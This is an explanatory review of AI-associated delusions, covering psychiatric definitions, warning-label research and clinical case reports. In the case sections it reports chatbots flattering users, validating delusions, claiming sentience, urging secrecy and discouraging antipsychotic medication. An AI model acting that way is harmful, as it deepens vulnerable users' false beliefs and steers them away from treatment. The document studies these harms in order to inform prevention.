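# Mental health harms from conversational AI, and whether warnings protect vulnerable users

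## What AI-associated delusions are, and what a warning is meant to do

AI-associated delusions are false beliefs that arise, take shape or worsen while a person uses an AI chatbot, and that the person keeps despite contrary evidence. A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers messages in fluent everyday language. Since 2025, psychiatrists, journalists and families have described people who came to believe, over days or months of chatbot use, that they had a mission to save the world, that the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it returned their love. Newspapers call this "AI psychosis". "AI-associated" is a more cautious term because it means that the belief and the chatbot use occurred together, without implying that either caused the other.

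The cheapest remedy is a warning, a line of text on the screen about what the chatbot is or how it can mislead. Psychiatry and existing research on warnings on bottles, machines and file cabinets can help show whether such a line can protect somebody who is losing touch with reality.

### Delusion, psychosis and mania

Psychiatrists define delusions using two manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, which Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) compare in *An Echo Chamber of One*. The DSM-5-TR defines a delusion as a fixed belief "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The ICD-11 adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture, which excludes ordinary religious conviction. Someone who thinks he has proved a theorem because a chatbot praised the proof, but drops the idea when a mathematician points out the error, is not deluded,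 because his belief was not fixed. Psychiatrists also recognize overvalued ideas, which fall between such mistakes and delusions. They take over a person's life, but the person does not hold them with the complete certainty of a delusion. In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) suspect that some of the reported cases are overvalued ideas.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Besides delusions, it can include hallucinations, which are perceptions with no outside source, such as hearing a voice in an empty room, and disorganised thinking, which shows in speech that changes topic so often that listeners cannot follow. Like fever, psychosis is a state that many conditions can cause. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of a Tennessee medical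 centre for patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The 28 patients had seven different primary diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression.

Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy in which people sleep little, talk fast and take on grand plans. It can progress to psychosis, often with grandiose delusions, but many people with mania have no delusions. Sleep loss is both a sign of mania and a trigger for it, which matters because chatbots are available all night.

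First-episode psychosis is the first time a person becomes psychotic. Bergson and colleagues counted an episode as the first if the treating team documented the AI interaction during the patient's first psychiatric presentation for psychotic symptoms. People at that point usually have no diagnosis of psychosis, so they would not think a notice addressed to "people with a psychotic illness" applied to them.

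### How a chatbot produces a reply

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models, programs that encode statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. A model uses the conversation so far to calculate which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. OpenAI acknowledges in its privacy policy that the most likely words "may not be the most factually accurate" (March 2026 copy in ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*). Many products now add web searches and other checks, but they still rely mainly on predicting words.

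A fabrication is a false statement, such as an invented court case, that a model presents as confidently as a true one. Engineers usually call this "hallucination", but psychiatrists use that word for a symptom. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users even when they are wrong, and it comes in large part from training on human ratings. The two faults compound each other. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a fabrication can supply confident support for the irrational belief that a sycophantic model validates.

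The model also bases its predictions on the user's own messages. A strange idea in one message therefore shapes the reply, and the reply shapes the next message. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the user and chatbot strengthen a false belief in this way. Au Yeung and colleagues see this two-way influence as the main difference from social media, where influence runs largely from the feed to the reader.

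### From a hypothesis to the first cases

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. As Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, he reasoned that users experience a "cognitive dissonance" because the exchange feels like talking with a person, yet they know they are talking to a machine. That tension might trigger psychosis in someone predisposed to it, especially if the replies supported the person's stranger ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases yet and made up his examples, including a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who has worked out with it how to save the planet. His hypothesis was narrower than many later headlines because it concerned people already prone to psychosis.

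Press reports began in the spring of 2025. *Rolling Stone* wrote on 4 May about people losing partners to spiritual fantasies that chatbots had encouraged, the *New York Times* followed on 13 June, and *Futurism* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported more cases over the summer. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose, by Dolan's account, from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June, around the time of an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that critics called overly sycophantic. Users, relatives and journalists had been emailing Østergaard about very long sessions that ended in firmly held false beliefs. He then wrote a follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), in which he asked for clinical case series and for experiments that vary how readily a chatbot agrees. Such emails and press reports are evidence that these episodes occur, but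 they can't show how often, because they come from people who have an episode to report.

Clinical papers came next, though Augustin (2025), in *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, still drew on cases from the American press. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, described a patient from their own practice, a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. Their university in San Francisco, UCSF (2026), calls it probably the first clinically described case in a peer-reviewed journal. On 30 December 2025, Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, reported another case, alongside a drug-induced psychosis. Pierre and colleagues knew of one earlier case, a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion, but that was a poisoning, not a belief that developed in conversation.

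By October 2026, Bergson and colleagues had reported in *JAMA Psychiatry* on a search of 215,712 patients' records. Østergaard had meanwhile moved from asking a question to giving advice. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he urges anyone with a severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, to be cautious.

### The dispute over the name

Clinicians agree that "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis, but they differ on whether to use the phrase. Hudon and Stip keep it as a descriptive label in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (2025). Bergson and colleagues use a working definition of chatbot use that worsened a psychosis. They separately count patients whose delusions featured AI but who had no documented chatbot use.

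The word "psychosis" is open to question because the reported cases consist mostly of delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues found few reports of hallucinations, and classical disorganised speech was not prominent. The alternative term "AI-associated delusions" reflects this. Sim notes in *AI-Associated Delusions and the Dark Side of Chatbots* that a paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* uses the term in its title. Tong and colleagues see a closer likeness to schizophrenia, citing bizarre beliefs, dramatic changes in behaviour and social withdrawal. In schizophrenia, social withdrawal is one of the "negative" symptoms, which involve a loss of normal drive and feeling. Au Yeung and colleagues instead interpret the withdrawal as a sign that these people have redirected their sociability towards the chatbot rather than lost it. Both teams work largely from press accounts, which are a poor basis for telling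 whether sociability has been redirected or lost.

The word "AI" is the bigger problem, because "AI psychosis" suggests that AI caused the psychosis. Some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill, and the chatbot may then supply only the theme of the delusion, as radio and television did for earlier generations. Pierre prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Tong and colleagues choose "AI-induced psychosis" because it ties the symptoms to a trigger. They state that they do not mean "induced" causally, but the word suggests causation. Au Yeung and colleagues say the popular label is stigmatising and is already used too broadly, to cover emotional dependence on a chatbot and mania without psychosis. Existing diagnoses, such as the ICD-11's acute and transient psychotic disorder, may fit some patients well enough.

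The case for a distinct label is mainly practical. Doctors who have a name for a pattern are more likely to ask about it, researchers need shared criteria before they can count cases, and regulators could log cases as they log the side effects of drugs. The pattern is also new, because a chatbot can reply to a user's delusional ideas in a way that a television cannot. Pierre and colleagues concluded from their patient's chat logs that the chatbot had helped to form her delusions. "AI-associated delusions" suits the present evidence best because it names the symptom found in the reports without asserting a cause. The term leaves out mania without delusions, which therefore needs separate mention.

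### Four kinds of notice

Companies were putting notices on chatbots before psychiatrists began debating a name for AI-associated delusions. The most common is the accuracy disclaimer, a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes or is not a professional. A screenshot in Microsoft's *Hugging Chat* shows that HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chatbot, carried the line "Generated content may be inaccurate or false" in February 2024. In November 2025 Google was testing "Double-check important information" beneath its AI search summaries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison objected to ChatGPT's early disclaimer, "may produce inaccurate information", because it implied that errors were occasional, when the model could make up several more things to support the first.

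An AI disclosure is a notice, or a repeated reminder, that the chatbot is not human. The experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a plain one, a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Such a notice corrects the belief that a person is typing the replies. It does not contradict a user who believes the AI has become conscious, because that user already thinks it is an AI.

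Another banner in the same experiment was a sycophancy warning about the chatbot: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A longer version added that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being. Of the standing notices, the sycophancy warning is the most relevant to delusional spirals, because it addresses how far users can treat the chatbot's agreement as evidence that they are right.

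A crisis referral directs a person in danger to human help. In the United States, this is usually the national Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, reached by calling or texting 988. The other notices can stay on screen for every user, but a referral normally appears only after software detects a sign of danger in the messages. Dolan reports that Østergaard would like developers to extend the idea to psychosis, so that chatbots would steer users who talk of hidden messages or a supernatural identity towards mental-health resources. Detection is a weak point, however. Au Yeung and colleagues cite simulated conversations from 2025 in which chatbots offered some safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one.

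### The steps from notice to act

Research on warnings developed around consumer products and workplaces. Its best-known framework is the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, developed by the psychologist Michael Wogalter and others. In this model, a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. According to Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue*, before any behaviour changes, the receiver has to switch attention to the message and keep it there, understand and remember it, fit it to existing beliefs and attitudes, and find the motivation to comply. Conzola and Wogalter (2001) stress in *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* that the process can stop at any stage.

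Chatbots call for a slightly different list. The danger lies in what the user comes to believe about the world, so a lower opinion of the product is not enough. A notice that reduces harm has to pass six steps:

1. The user notices it.
2. The user understands it.
3. The user believes it.
4. The user applies it to their own conversation.
5. The user loosens or drops the false belief.
6. The user acts differently, for instance by going to bed, asking a friend or seeing a doctor.

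*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews good evidence from other fields on the early steps. People notice warnings that are large, high in contrast and close to the hazard in time and place. In one experiment, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were using. But the more often people encounter a warning, the less likely they are to notice it. A permanent line under the text box is in the right place, but a heavy user encounters it hundreds of times. Changing the text can help. In research on alcohol labels, people learned more about the hazards from rotated warnings than from a single label.

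To make a warning easy to understand, Wogalter and colleagues recommend four components: a signal word such as "Warning", the hazard, its consequences, and an instruction for avoiding it. Most chatbot notices lack some of these. HuggingChat's line gives a hazard but no consequences or instruction. Google's gives an instruction but no reason for it. The longer sycophancy banner gives a hazard and a consequence but no instruction.

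Whether people believe a warning depends partly on how credible its source seems, and here users weigh a short, impersonal line against a chatbot that may have been praising them for weeks. Personal relevance also matters, and a standing banner isn't tailored to the user. Heavy drinkers were among those more likely to notice alcohol warnings, and in another experiment people complied more often with a warning that contained their name.

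Delusions differ from other hazards at the fifth step. A warning is one more piece of contrary evidence, and a delusion by definition persists despite such evidence. If a warning helps at all, it probably helps early, while the idea is still a suspicion or a hope. Behaviour, the last step, is the proper test of any warning, but it is expensive and sometimes risky to observe, so researchers often ask people what they intend to do instead.

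The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows that people can read and believe a warning without clearly changing their judgement of their own conduct. In it, 2,610 adults discussed a real quarrel of their own, over eight turns, with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's conduct as justified. Those who saw the short sycophancy warning placed less moral trust in the chatbot than those who saw no banner. The difference was small but clear (0.18 standard deviations), so at least some of them had read the warning and believed it. They were only 0.08 standard deviations less convinced that they had been in the right, too little to distinguish from chance, and their willingness to apologise or make amends hardly changed. A modest benefit remains possible, because the margin of error for that conviction includes a reduction of up to 0.19, more than the 0.15 that the team had set in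 advance as the smallest effect worth finding.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warning may have failed at the fourth step, since people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Or the warning may not have changed the feeling of being understood, which may be how flattery influences people. They did not test these explanations against each other. Their participants were also adults from an online panel considering an ordinary disagreement, which is much easier to reconsider than a delusion. The patient whom Pierre and colleagues treated understood well how language models work, and ChatGPT's many encouraging replies included a caveat that it could never replace her real brother. Hours after that night's session, she was in hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.

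## Three views of the harm and its remedy

People who want to prevent AI-associated delusions disagree about where to intervene. Some would tell users more about chatbots' faults, and some would make companies change how chatbots behave. Others, many of them psychiatrists, would focus on the illness they think underlies most cases.

A single case can seem to support more than one remedy. The patient whom Pierre and colleagues treated later relapsed. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) note in *Characterizing the spiral* that by then she had stopped taking antipsychotic drugs and gone back to the chatbot. A doctor might blame the relapse on stopping the drugs, and a critic of the industry might blame it on the chatbot, but one case is not enough to determine which mattered more.

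### Inform the user

Many writers want to rely heavily on informing users, though few defend information as the only remedy. They argue that adults should be free to use chatbots if they know the risks, just as they are free to drink, gamble and climb ladders. Chatbots are legal, most people use them without losing touch with reality, and a heavy restriction would affect all of these users, including those with nowhere else to turn. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of people who used chatbots for mental health support, in which 90.1% gave accessibility as a reason and 70.4% gave low cost. In the paper's own study of 584 users of generative AI, 29.3% had sought emotional support or coping advice from it, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. People in severe distress would therefore lose the most from a restriction,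 but they are also the most exposed to a bad reply.

Refoua and colleagues would teach users to check a chatbot's answers and to monitor their own state, for example by noticing when the chats have begun to replace friends. They advise users to be particularly alert when replies feel consistently affirming, because this may reflect the system's design and not the quality of the user's reasoning. Their checklist has users ask themselves questions such as whether they feel anxious when they cannot reach the AI. The American Psychological Association gives more concrete advice in its guide for patients, which is summarised in epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). It advises people to verify what the AI recommends and to cap their use so that it does not crowd out sleep, work or social contact. Most on-screen notices lack such instructions, and the advice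 on sleep is directly relevant to mania.

Notices are also cheap and quick to add. A company can put a sentence on a screen in an afternoon, whereas retraining a model takes much longer and may introduce new faults. A legislature can prescribe the wording, and an inspector can check compliance by opening the app. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a model is too agreeable.

The most encouraging evidence on labels comes from social media. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants judged true and false news posts, and were randomly assigned to see either no labels or warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. On average, the labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%.

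Martel and Rand also tested whether labels fail or backfire with people who distrust fact-checkers. They developed a measure of trust in fact-checkers and validated it on a separate sample of 1,000 people. The labels had a smaller effect on the most distrustful participants, but still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. This is the more interesting result for chatbots, because a user who trusts the chatbot above everyone else may well distrust whoever wrote the warning.

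Chatbot warnings differ from fact-checkers' labels in ways that limit the comparison, however. A fact-checker's label appears on one post and means that someone checked its claim and found it false or misleading. A standing notice under a chatbot's text box covers every reply, so it doesn't help the user tell sound replies from unsound ones. The news posts also concerned other people's affairs, whereas a user in a delusional spiral may have spent weeks on his idea, and it may have become the most important thing in his life. Martel, quoted in *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024), says that labels "aren't perfect" and that platforms need other options, such as removal, for content that could do more harm.

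### Change the product

The main complaint of those who want the product changed is that a warning leaves the chatbot's behavior as it was. Their fullest evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), by a team based largely at Stanford University. The team obtained the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the team's criteria. Every participant received messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience or its abilities.

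Moore and colleagues think these misrepresentations were an early cause of the harm. Once users believed they were talking to a conscious being, they went on to make fantastical scientific discoveries or conduct a romance with it. The team therefore recommends that general-purpose chatbots not claim sentience or express romantic or platonic attachment to users. One objection is that people enjoy writing fiction with chatbots, and fictional characters have feelings. In response, Moore and colleagues cite one of their participants, who started out writing stories with the chatbot and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a character.

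They are also sceptical of notices, at least of crisis referrals. Many participants had repeated crises while messaging, which suggests to the team that a helpline number may not work for everyone. They propose exploring an alternative in which human crisis responders review chats flagged by software, then join the conversation. However, when participants expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases. Some of the repeated crises may therefore have involved no referral at all, which weakens the evidence against referrals.

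The other half of the argument concerns the user's ability to act on a warning. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that people with mental illness are at greater risk from chatbots partly because they have impaired reality-testing, the ability to check ideas against evidence and other people's opinions. A warning relies on the user to do this checking. Psychosis also tends to take away insight, the awareness of being ill, so the people in most danger are the least likely to think a warning applies to them. Changing the chatbot's behaviour requires nothing of the user. For similar reasons, safety engineers prefer to remove a machine's hazard or put a guard around it, and rely on a warning when neither will do.

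On 9 December 2025, 42 US attorneys general, from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to object to "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They call an output delusional if it is false or likely to mislead, and they include outputs in which the chatbot presents itself as human-like. This is not the psychiatric sense of the word. The chatbot replies they quote include "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'".

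The attorneys general trace the problem to training on human ratings, which engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. They write that giving too much weight to quick thumbs-up ratings can produce a model that validates doubts, fuels anger and urges impulsive actions. They asked the companies to commit to 16 demands by 16 January 2026. They want companies to test models for these outputs before release, allow independent audits, keep safety decisions separate from the pursuit of revenue, log incidents publicly, and recall a product if they cannot stem its dangerous outputs.

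A recall treats the chatbot as defective, not merely risky. The attorneys general list the duty to warn users and the duty not to market defective products as separate obligations under state law. On that reading, a company could give users an excellent warning and still be liable for what the chatbot wrote.

The letter is weak evidence about delusions. Its incidents come largely from newspapers and lawsuits, and they range from psychosis to teenage suicide, sexual conversations with children and a poisoning. The attorneys general also state, without citing a source, that these outputs have harmed "people without prior vulnerabilities". Sceptical psychiatrists doubt this claim most.

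### Treat the illness

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he read about "AI psychosis" in the news. He says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* that no such wave appeared in emergency departments or outpatient clinics. He considers it "very rare" for a chatbot to set off psychosis in someone with no history of it.

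Torous thinks press accounts mislead because they may leave out medical context, such as a family history of schizophrenia. Even when a chatbot seems to have started the problem, he often finds the person was also staying up all night and avoiding other people, which can push someone with a genetic predisposition into psychosis. He also objects that the label is now so broad that it hides the few people whose psychosis a chatbot may have caused.

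Heavy chatbot use may be a result of the illness. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at UCSF, gives the example of a patient who takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. Similarly, people who are becoming psychotic may use chatbots more and talk to them more about their delusions. Sarma also allows that a chatbot could make an episode worse, or bring it on sooner, in someone who would have had one anyway.

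History gives this view some support. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have long woven books, films and new technologies into their delusions. When a patient believes that the television is sending him messages, nobody concludes that television causes psychosis. The patient needs treatment, and the content of the delusion is secondary. Torous gives the example of a person who is developing schizophrenia and starts to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. That person would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot.

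Torous does not think that all the cases are like this one. With Matthew Flathers, a software engineer, and Spencer Roux, who has lived with schizophrenia, he sorted them by what the chatbot contributed. In *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, Flathers, Roux and Torous (2026) distinguish four roles:

| Role of the chatbot | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | It brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | A father's question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of chat and delusions about formulas that alter reality |
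| Amplifier | It worsens symptoms that the person already had | An Australian woman's early psychotic symptoms worsened when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs |
| Coauthor | It takes part in developing a harmful narrative | A man broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow after a chatbot companion encouraged his assassination plan |
| Object | It becomes the focus of the delusion | A Florida man's grief over a lost ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with police |

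Torous himself uses the Windsor case to illustrate the coauthor role. The other three examples come from the paper's opening and fit the definitions beside them, though press reports alone can't confirm the match. The roles can also overlap. For example, a user may believe the chatbot is divine, which makes it the object, while its agreement worsens an existing psychosis.

The typology is meant to match remedies to the chatbot's role. Where the chatbot is only the object, the patient needs ordinary treatment for psychosis. Where it is an amplifier, a doctor should also ask about the chats, and a company could help by changing them. Torous describes someone who is managing a known illness well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps them up at night and away from other people. Taking away the chatbot might prevent a good deal of harm in this case, unlike in the schizophrenia example.

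How many of the reported cases count as a chatbot acting as a catalyst depends on how strictly the term is defined. Torous first describes a catalyst as a chatbot that triggers symptoms in a person with no history of psychotic illness. Later in the same interview, he describes a person who was *not likely to develop* the illness, which is a much harder condition to meet. Nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode, and many people who have one would have fallen ill without a chatbot. A fair number of the reported cases could meet the first definition, but almost no single case can be shown to meet the second, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot.

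The absence of a surge in psychosis cases is good evidence against a large effect. If chatbots were making many healthy people psychotic, emergency departments would be fuller, whatever the patients thought had caused their illness. The absence is weaker evidence against a small effect, or against chatbots worsening psychosis in existing patients. Torous observes that people do not come to hospital saying that AI caused their symptoms. But a man who believes that he and ChatGPT have overturned physics is unlikely to say so, and doctors will often learn of the chats only if they ask.

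Augustin and colleagues reply to the argument from history. They suggest that earlier patients had delusions *about* technology, whereas some users now build their delusions *with* it. They cite press reports on Stein-Erik Soelberg, the Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. When his mother got angry at him for switching off their shared printer, ChatGPT reportedly described her reaction as fitting "someone protecting a surveillance asset". Augustin and colleagues present the idea as a working hypothesis and leave open whether the mechanism is new or a more intense form of an old one. Torous partly agrees. He says a chatbot "really does talk to you", and his list of risks includes conversations of thousands of messages, belief that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps the use of voice.

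### Where the views meet and where they part

Most who hold these views would accept some of the others' remedies. The attorneys general want a permanent warning on the screen where users type, as well as safer models. They also want companies to notify users directly when a chatbot has exposed them to harmful outputs. Such a notice would resemble a fact-checker's label more than any standing disclaimer does, because it would address something the chatbot had written to that user. Refoua and colleagues call for regulation alongside their checklist.

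Carlbring and Andersson regard "AI psychosis" as a modern form of a familiar illness, yet they propose five changes to chatbots because, they reason, a chatbot can agree with a user's delusion, unlike a book. Software would look for signs of delusion in the messages and switch the chatbot to a safer mode. The chatbot would acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing improbable beliefs, offer brief calming techniques and encourage contact with trusted people or professionals. It would give fewer hints of being a person, and in clinical products it would pass worrying conversations to trained staff.

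Torous takes a similar position in a 2026 commentary with Keshavan and Yassin, summarised in a table in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*. They list several ways in which chatbots may reinforce psychotic beliefs, and they support generative AI in care only with guardrails and a clinician's supervision. In a *JAMA Psychiatry* paper reported by *Psychiatric News* in 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues likewise ask clinicians to enquire about chatbot use and policymakers to consider stronger oversight of the products.

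Making a sick person sicker is also a harm, so a user's existing illness does not excuse the product. A warning is not enough to protect such users, because people developing a first episode seldom know that they are ill.

The remaining disagreement is largely about facts. How much harm a change to the product could prevent depends on whether chatbots help cause the harm or mainly attract people who are already falling ill. If they do help cause it, the mechanism matters, because a model that flatters too much needs a different fix from one that overwhelms people with text or keeps them up all night. The case for notices depends on the assumption that knowing about a fault protects people from it. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, and critics fear that repeated reminders could backfire. The case for redesign also needs evidence. Moore and colleagues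 recorded what chatbots, chiefly GPT-4o, wrote to 19 people who came to harm, but nobody knows how the same people would have fared with a chatbot that disagreed with them.

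## What the reported cases show

A single case cannot show whether chatbots help cause delusions or mainly attract people who are already falling ill, but some cases are much more informative than others. The most informative include a psychiatrist's examination, which can uncover drug use or an earlier illness, and the chat log, which shows who wrote what and in what order. Journalists often have the log but no examination. Support groups hear from many more people but can seldom check their accounts, and a lawsuit gives one side's version of events.

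### The patient who looked for her brother

Pierre and colleagues had both a clinical examination of their patient, whom they call Ms. A, and a log of her chats. Ms. A worked in medicine. She had a history of depression and anxiety but had never been psychotic or manic, and she took an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She began using GPT-4o after a spell on call that left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". Many of her questions were mundane, but she also tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years before, had made an AI copy of himself for her to discover. During another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy".

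ChatGPT told her that a "full consciousness download" of her brother was not possible, but it also listed traces he had left online and said that coming "digital resurrection tools" would let her create a convincing imitation of him. As her conviction grew, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." When she reached a psychiatric hospital several hours later, she was agitated and disorganised, her speech was hard to interrupt, and she believed that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared on an antipsychotic drug, and she went home about a week later.

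Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. Ms. A returned to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and asked it for therapy. ChatGPT had since switched to GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after air travel had again left her short of sleep, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother. This time she also thought that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital.

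Ms. A had lost sleep and was taking a stimulant before both episodes, but the chatbot clearly encouraged her only before the first. Pierre and colleagues accept that the second admission supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental, since those delusions arose largely without its help. That support is fairly weak, because someone who has recently been psychotic and has come off her medication may relapse with much less provocation than the first episode took. The log from the first episode is better evidence of the chatbot's role. Ms. A already had the idea of a hidden digital brother and wanted to find him. The chatbot brought up a technology that made the idea sound feasible, and it reassured her about her sanity.

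### Five more patients

Shah and Morrin (2026) quote from a log at greater length in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. Their patient, a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history, took psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, then slept about five hours in total over six nights. He talked to ChatGPT throughout that week. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania "usually comes with a loss of insight", but that he was checking in and wanting care. It took his question as a sign that he was well, although his thoughts were racing and he believed his brain was now perfect and scientists should study it.

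He declined olanzapine, an antipsychotic, in the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason. Doctors then detained him under the Mental Health Act. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The chatbot's effect on his treatment is easier to establish, because the log contains the advice and he told his doctors he was following it.

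ChatGPT also gave him sensible advice, telling him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. As with Ms. A, the encouragement far outweighed these cautions. When he asked whether its answers were correct, ChatGPT replied that they were "correct for your situation", which would have worked against any on-screen notice about possible mistakes. He also gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This was a single trial, reported without details, but it suggests that a chatbot could have replied differently.

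The remaining patients differ widely in age and psychiatric history. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents took away her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for a first episode of psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. A Danish man in his twenties, described in an August 2026 preprint, had no psychiatric history. Caldwell and Ho's patient was 41 and had previously become psychotic after using drugs.

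| Patient | Earlier illness | Drugs and physical causes | Sleep | What the chatbot wrote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man in his 30s (Shah and Morrin) | None known | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | About 5 hours in six nights | Affirmed a "spiritual awakening", played down mania, discouraged olanzapine | Compulsory admission, then recovery over several weeks |
| Girl of 13 (Aquilina) | Anxiety, low mood and suicidal thoughts; mood disorder in the family | Energy drinks, probable viral illness | Total insomnia in the week before hospital | Told her that someone she liked returned her feelings; suggested that she had supernatural powers | Mania cleared in 3 weeks; later depression and a bipolar diagnosis |
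| Man of 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Social anxiety; psychosis already under treatment | None reported | Not reported | Agreed that "all chemicals are poisons"; encouraged him to skip doses | Delusions weakened over about 3 months |
| Danish man in his twenties | None, and none in the family | None apart from some alcohol | About 8 hours a night by smartwatch | Confirmed his place in a secret resistance movement; urged secrecy | Out of hospital on the fifth day; well at 7 months |
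| Man of 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | Drug-induced psychosis, anxiety | Cannabis, testosterone, growth hormone | Very little | No replies quoted | Declined admission; no follow-up |

The Danish man's case is the hardest to explain by existing illness. He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks and for his master's thesis before he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. In the following weeks he came to believe he belonged to a movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT linked his thoughts to events in the news and advised him not to share them with people who did not understand him. He mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the hospital, but nobody there followed this up. His psychiatrist read the chat log only months later, after the patient had seen a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the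 journalist.

Both he and his psychiatrists believe that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. They may be right, but he was also finishing a thesis while several relatives were seriously ill, and first manic episodes often occur in early adulthood. His family also remembered him sleeping less than usual at the start, regardless of what his watch recorded. Seven months of good health is too short to rule out bipolar disorder. Follow-up proved important for the girl in London, whose mania cleared quickly. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. This makes the chatbot seem more like a trigger or an aggravating factor than the whole cause.

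The 19-year-old was already psychotic before the chatbot became involved. He was finding coded messages in online media, and his medication had helped only a little after six weeks. His doctors might have concluded that the drug did not work if a peer-support worker had not won his trust and learned about the chatbot, Noah, which was influencing his daily decision about whether to take it. They switched him to a monthly injection, which removed that decision. Over four weekly sessions, they also explained that chatbots are sycophantic and can reinforce unsafe beliefs, and they agreed with him to delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory and limit its use to short supervised tasks. They talked about the harm Noah's advice had done instead of arguing about whether Noah was right.

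Of everything in these cases, those sessions come closest to a sycophancy warning for a person with psychosis. He came to feel that the chatbot had misled him, but he heard the warning from people he knew, over a month. During that time he was also receiving an antipsychotic by injection and going to a social group, and his stability closely followed the injections. Nobody can tell how much the explanation contributed, let alone what a one-line warning on a screen would have done.

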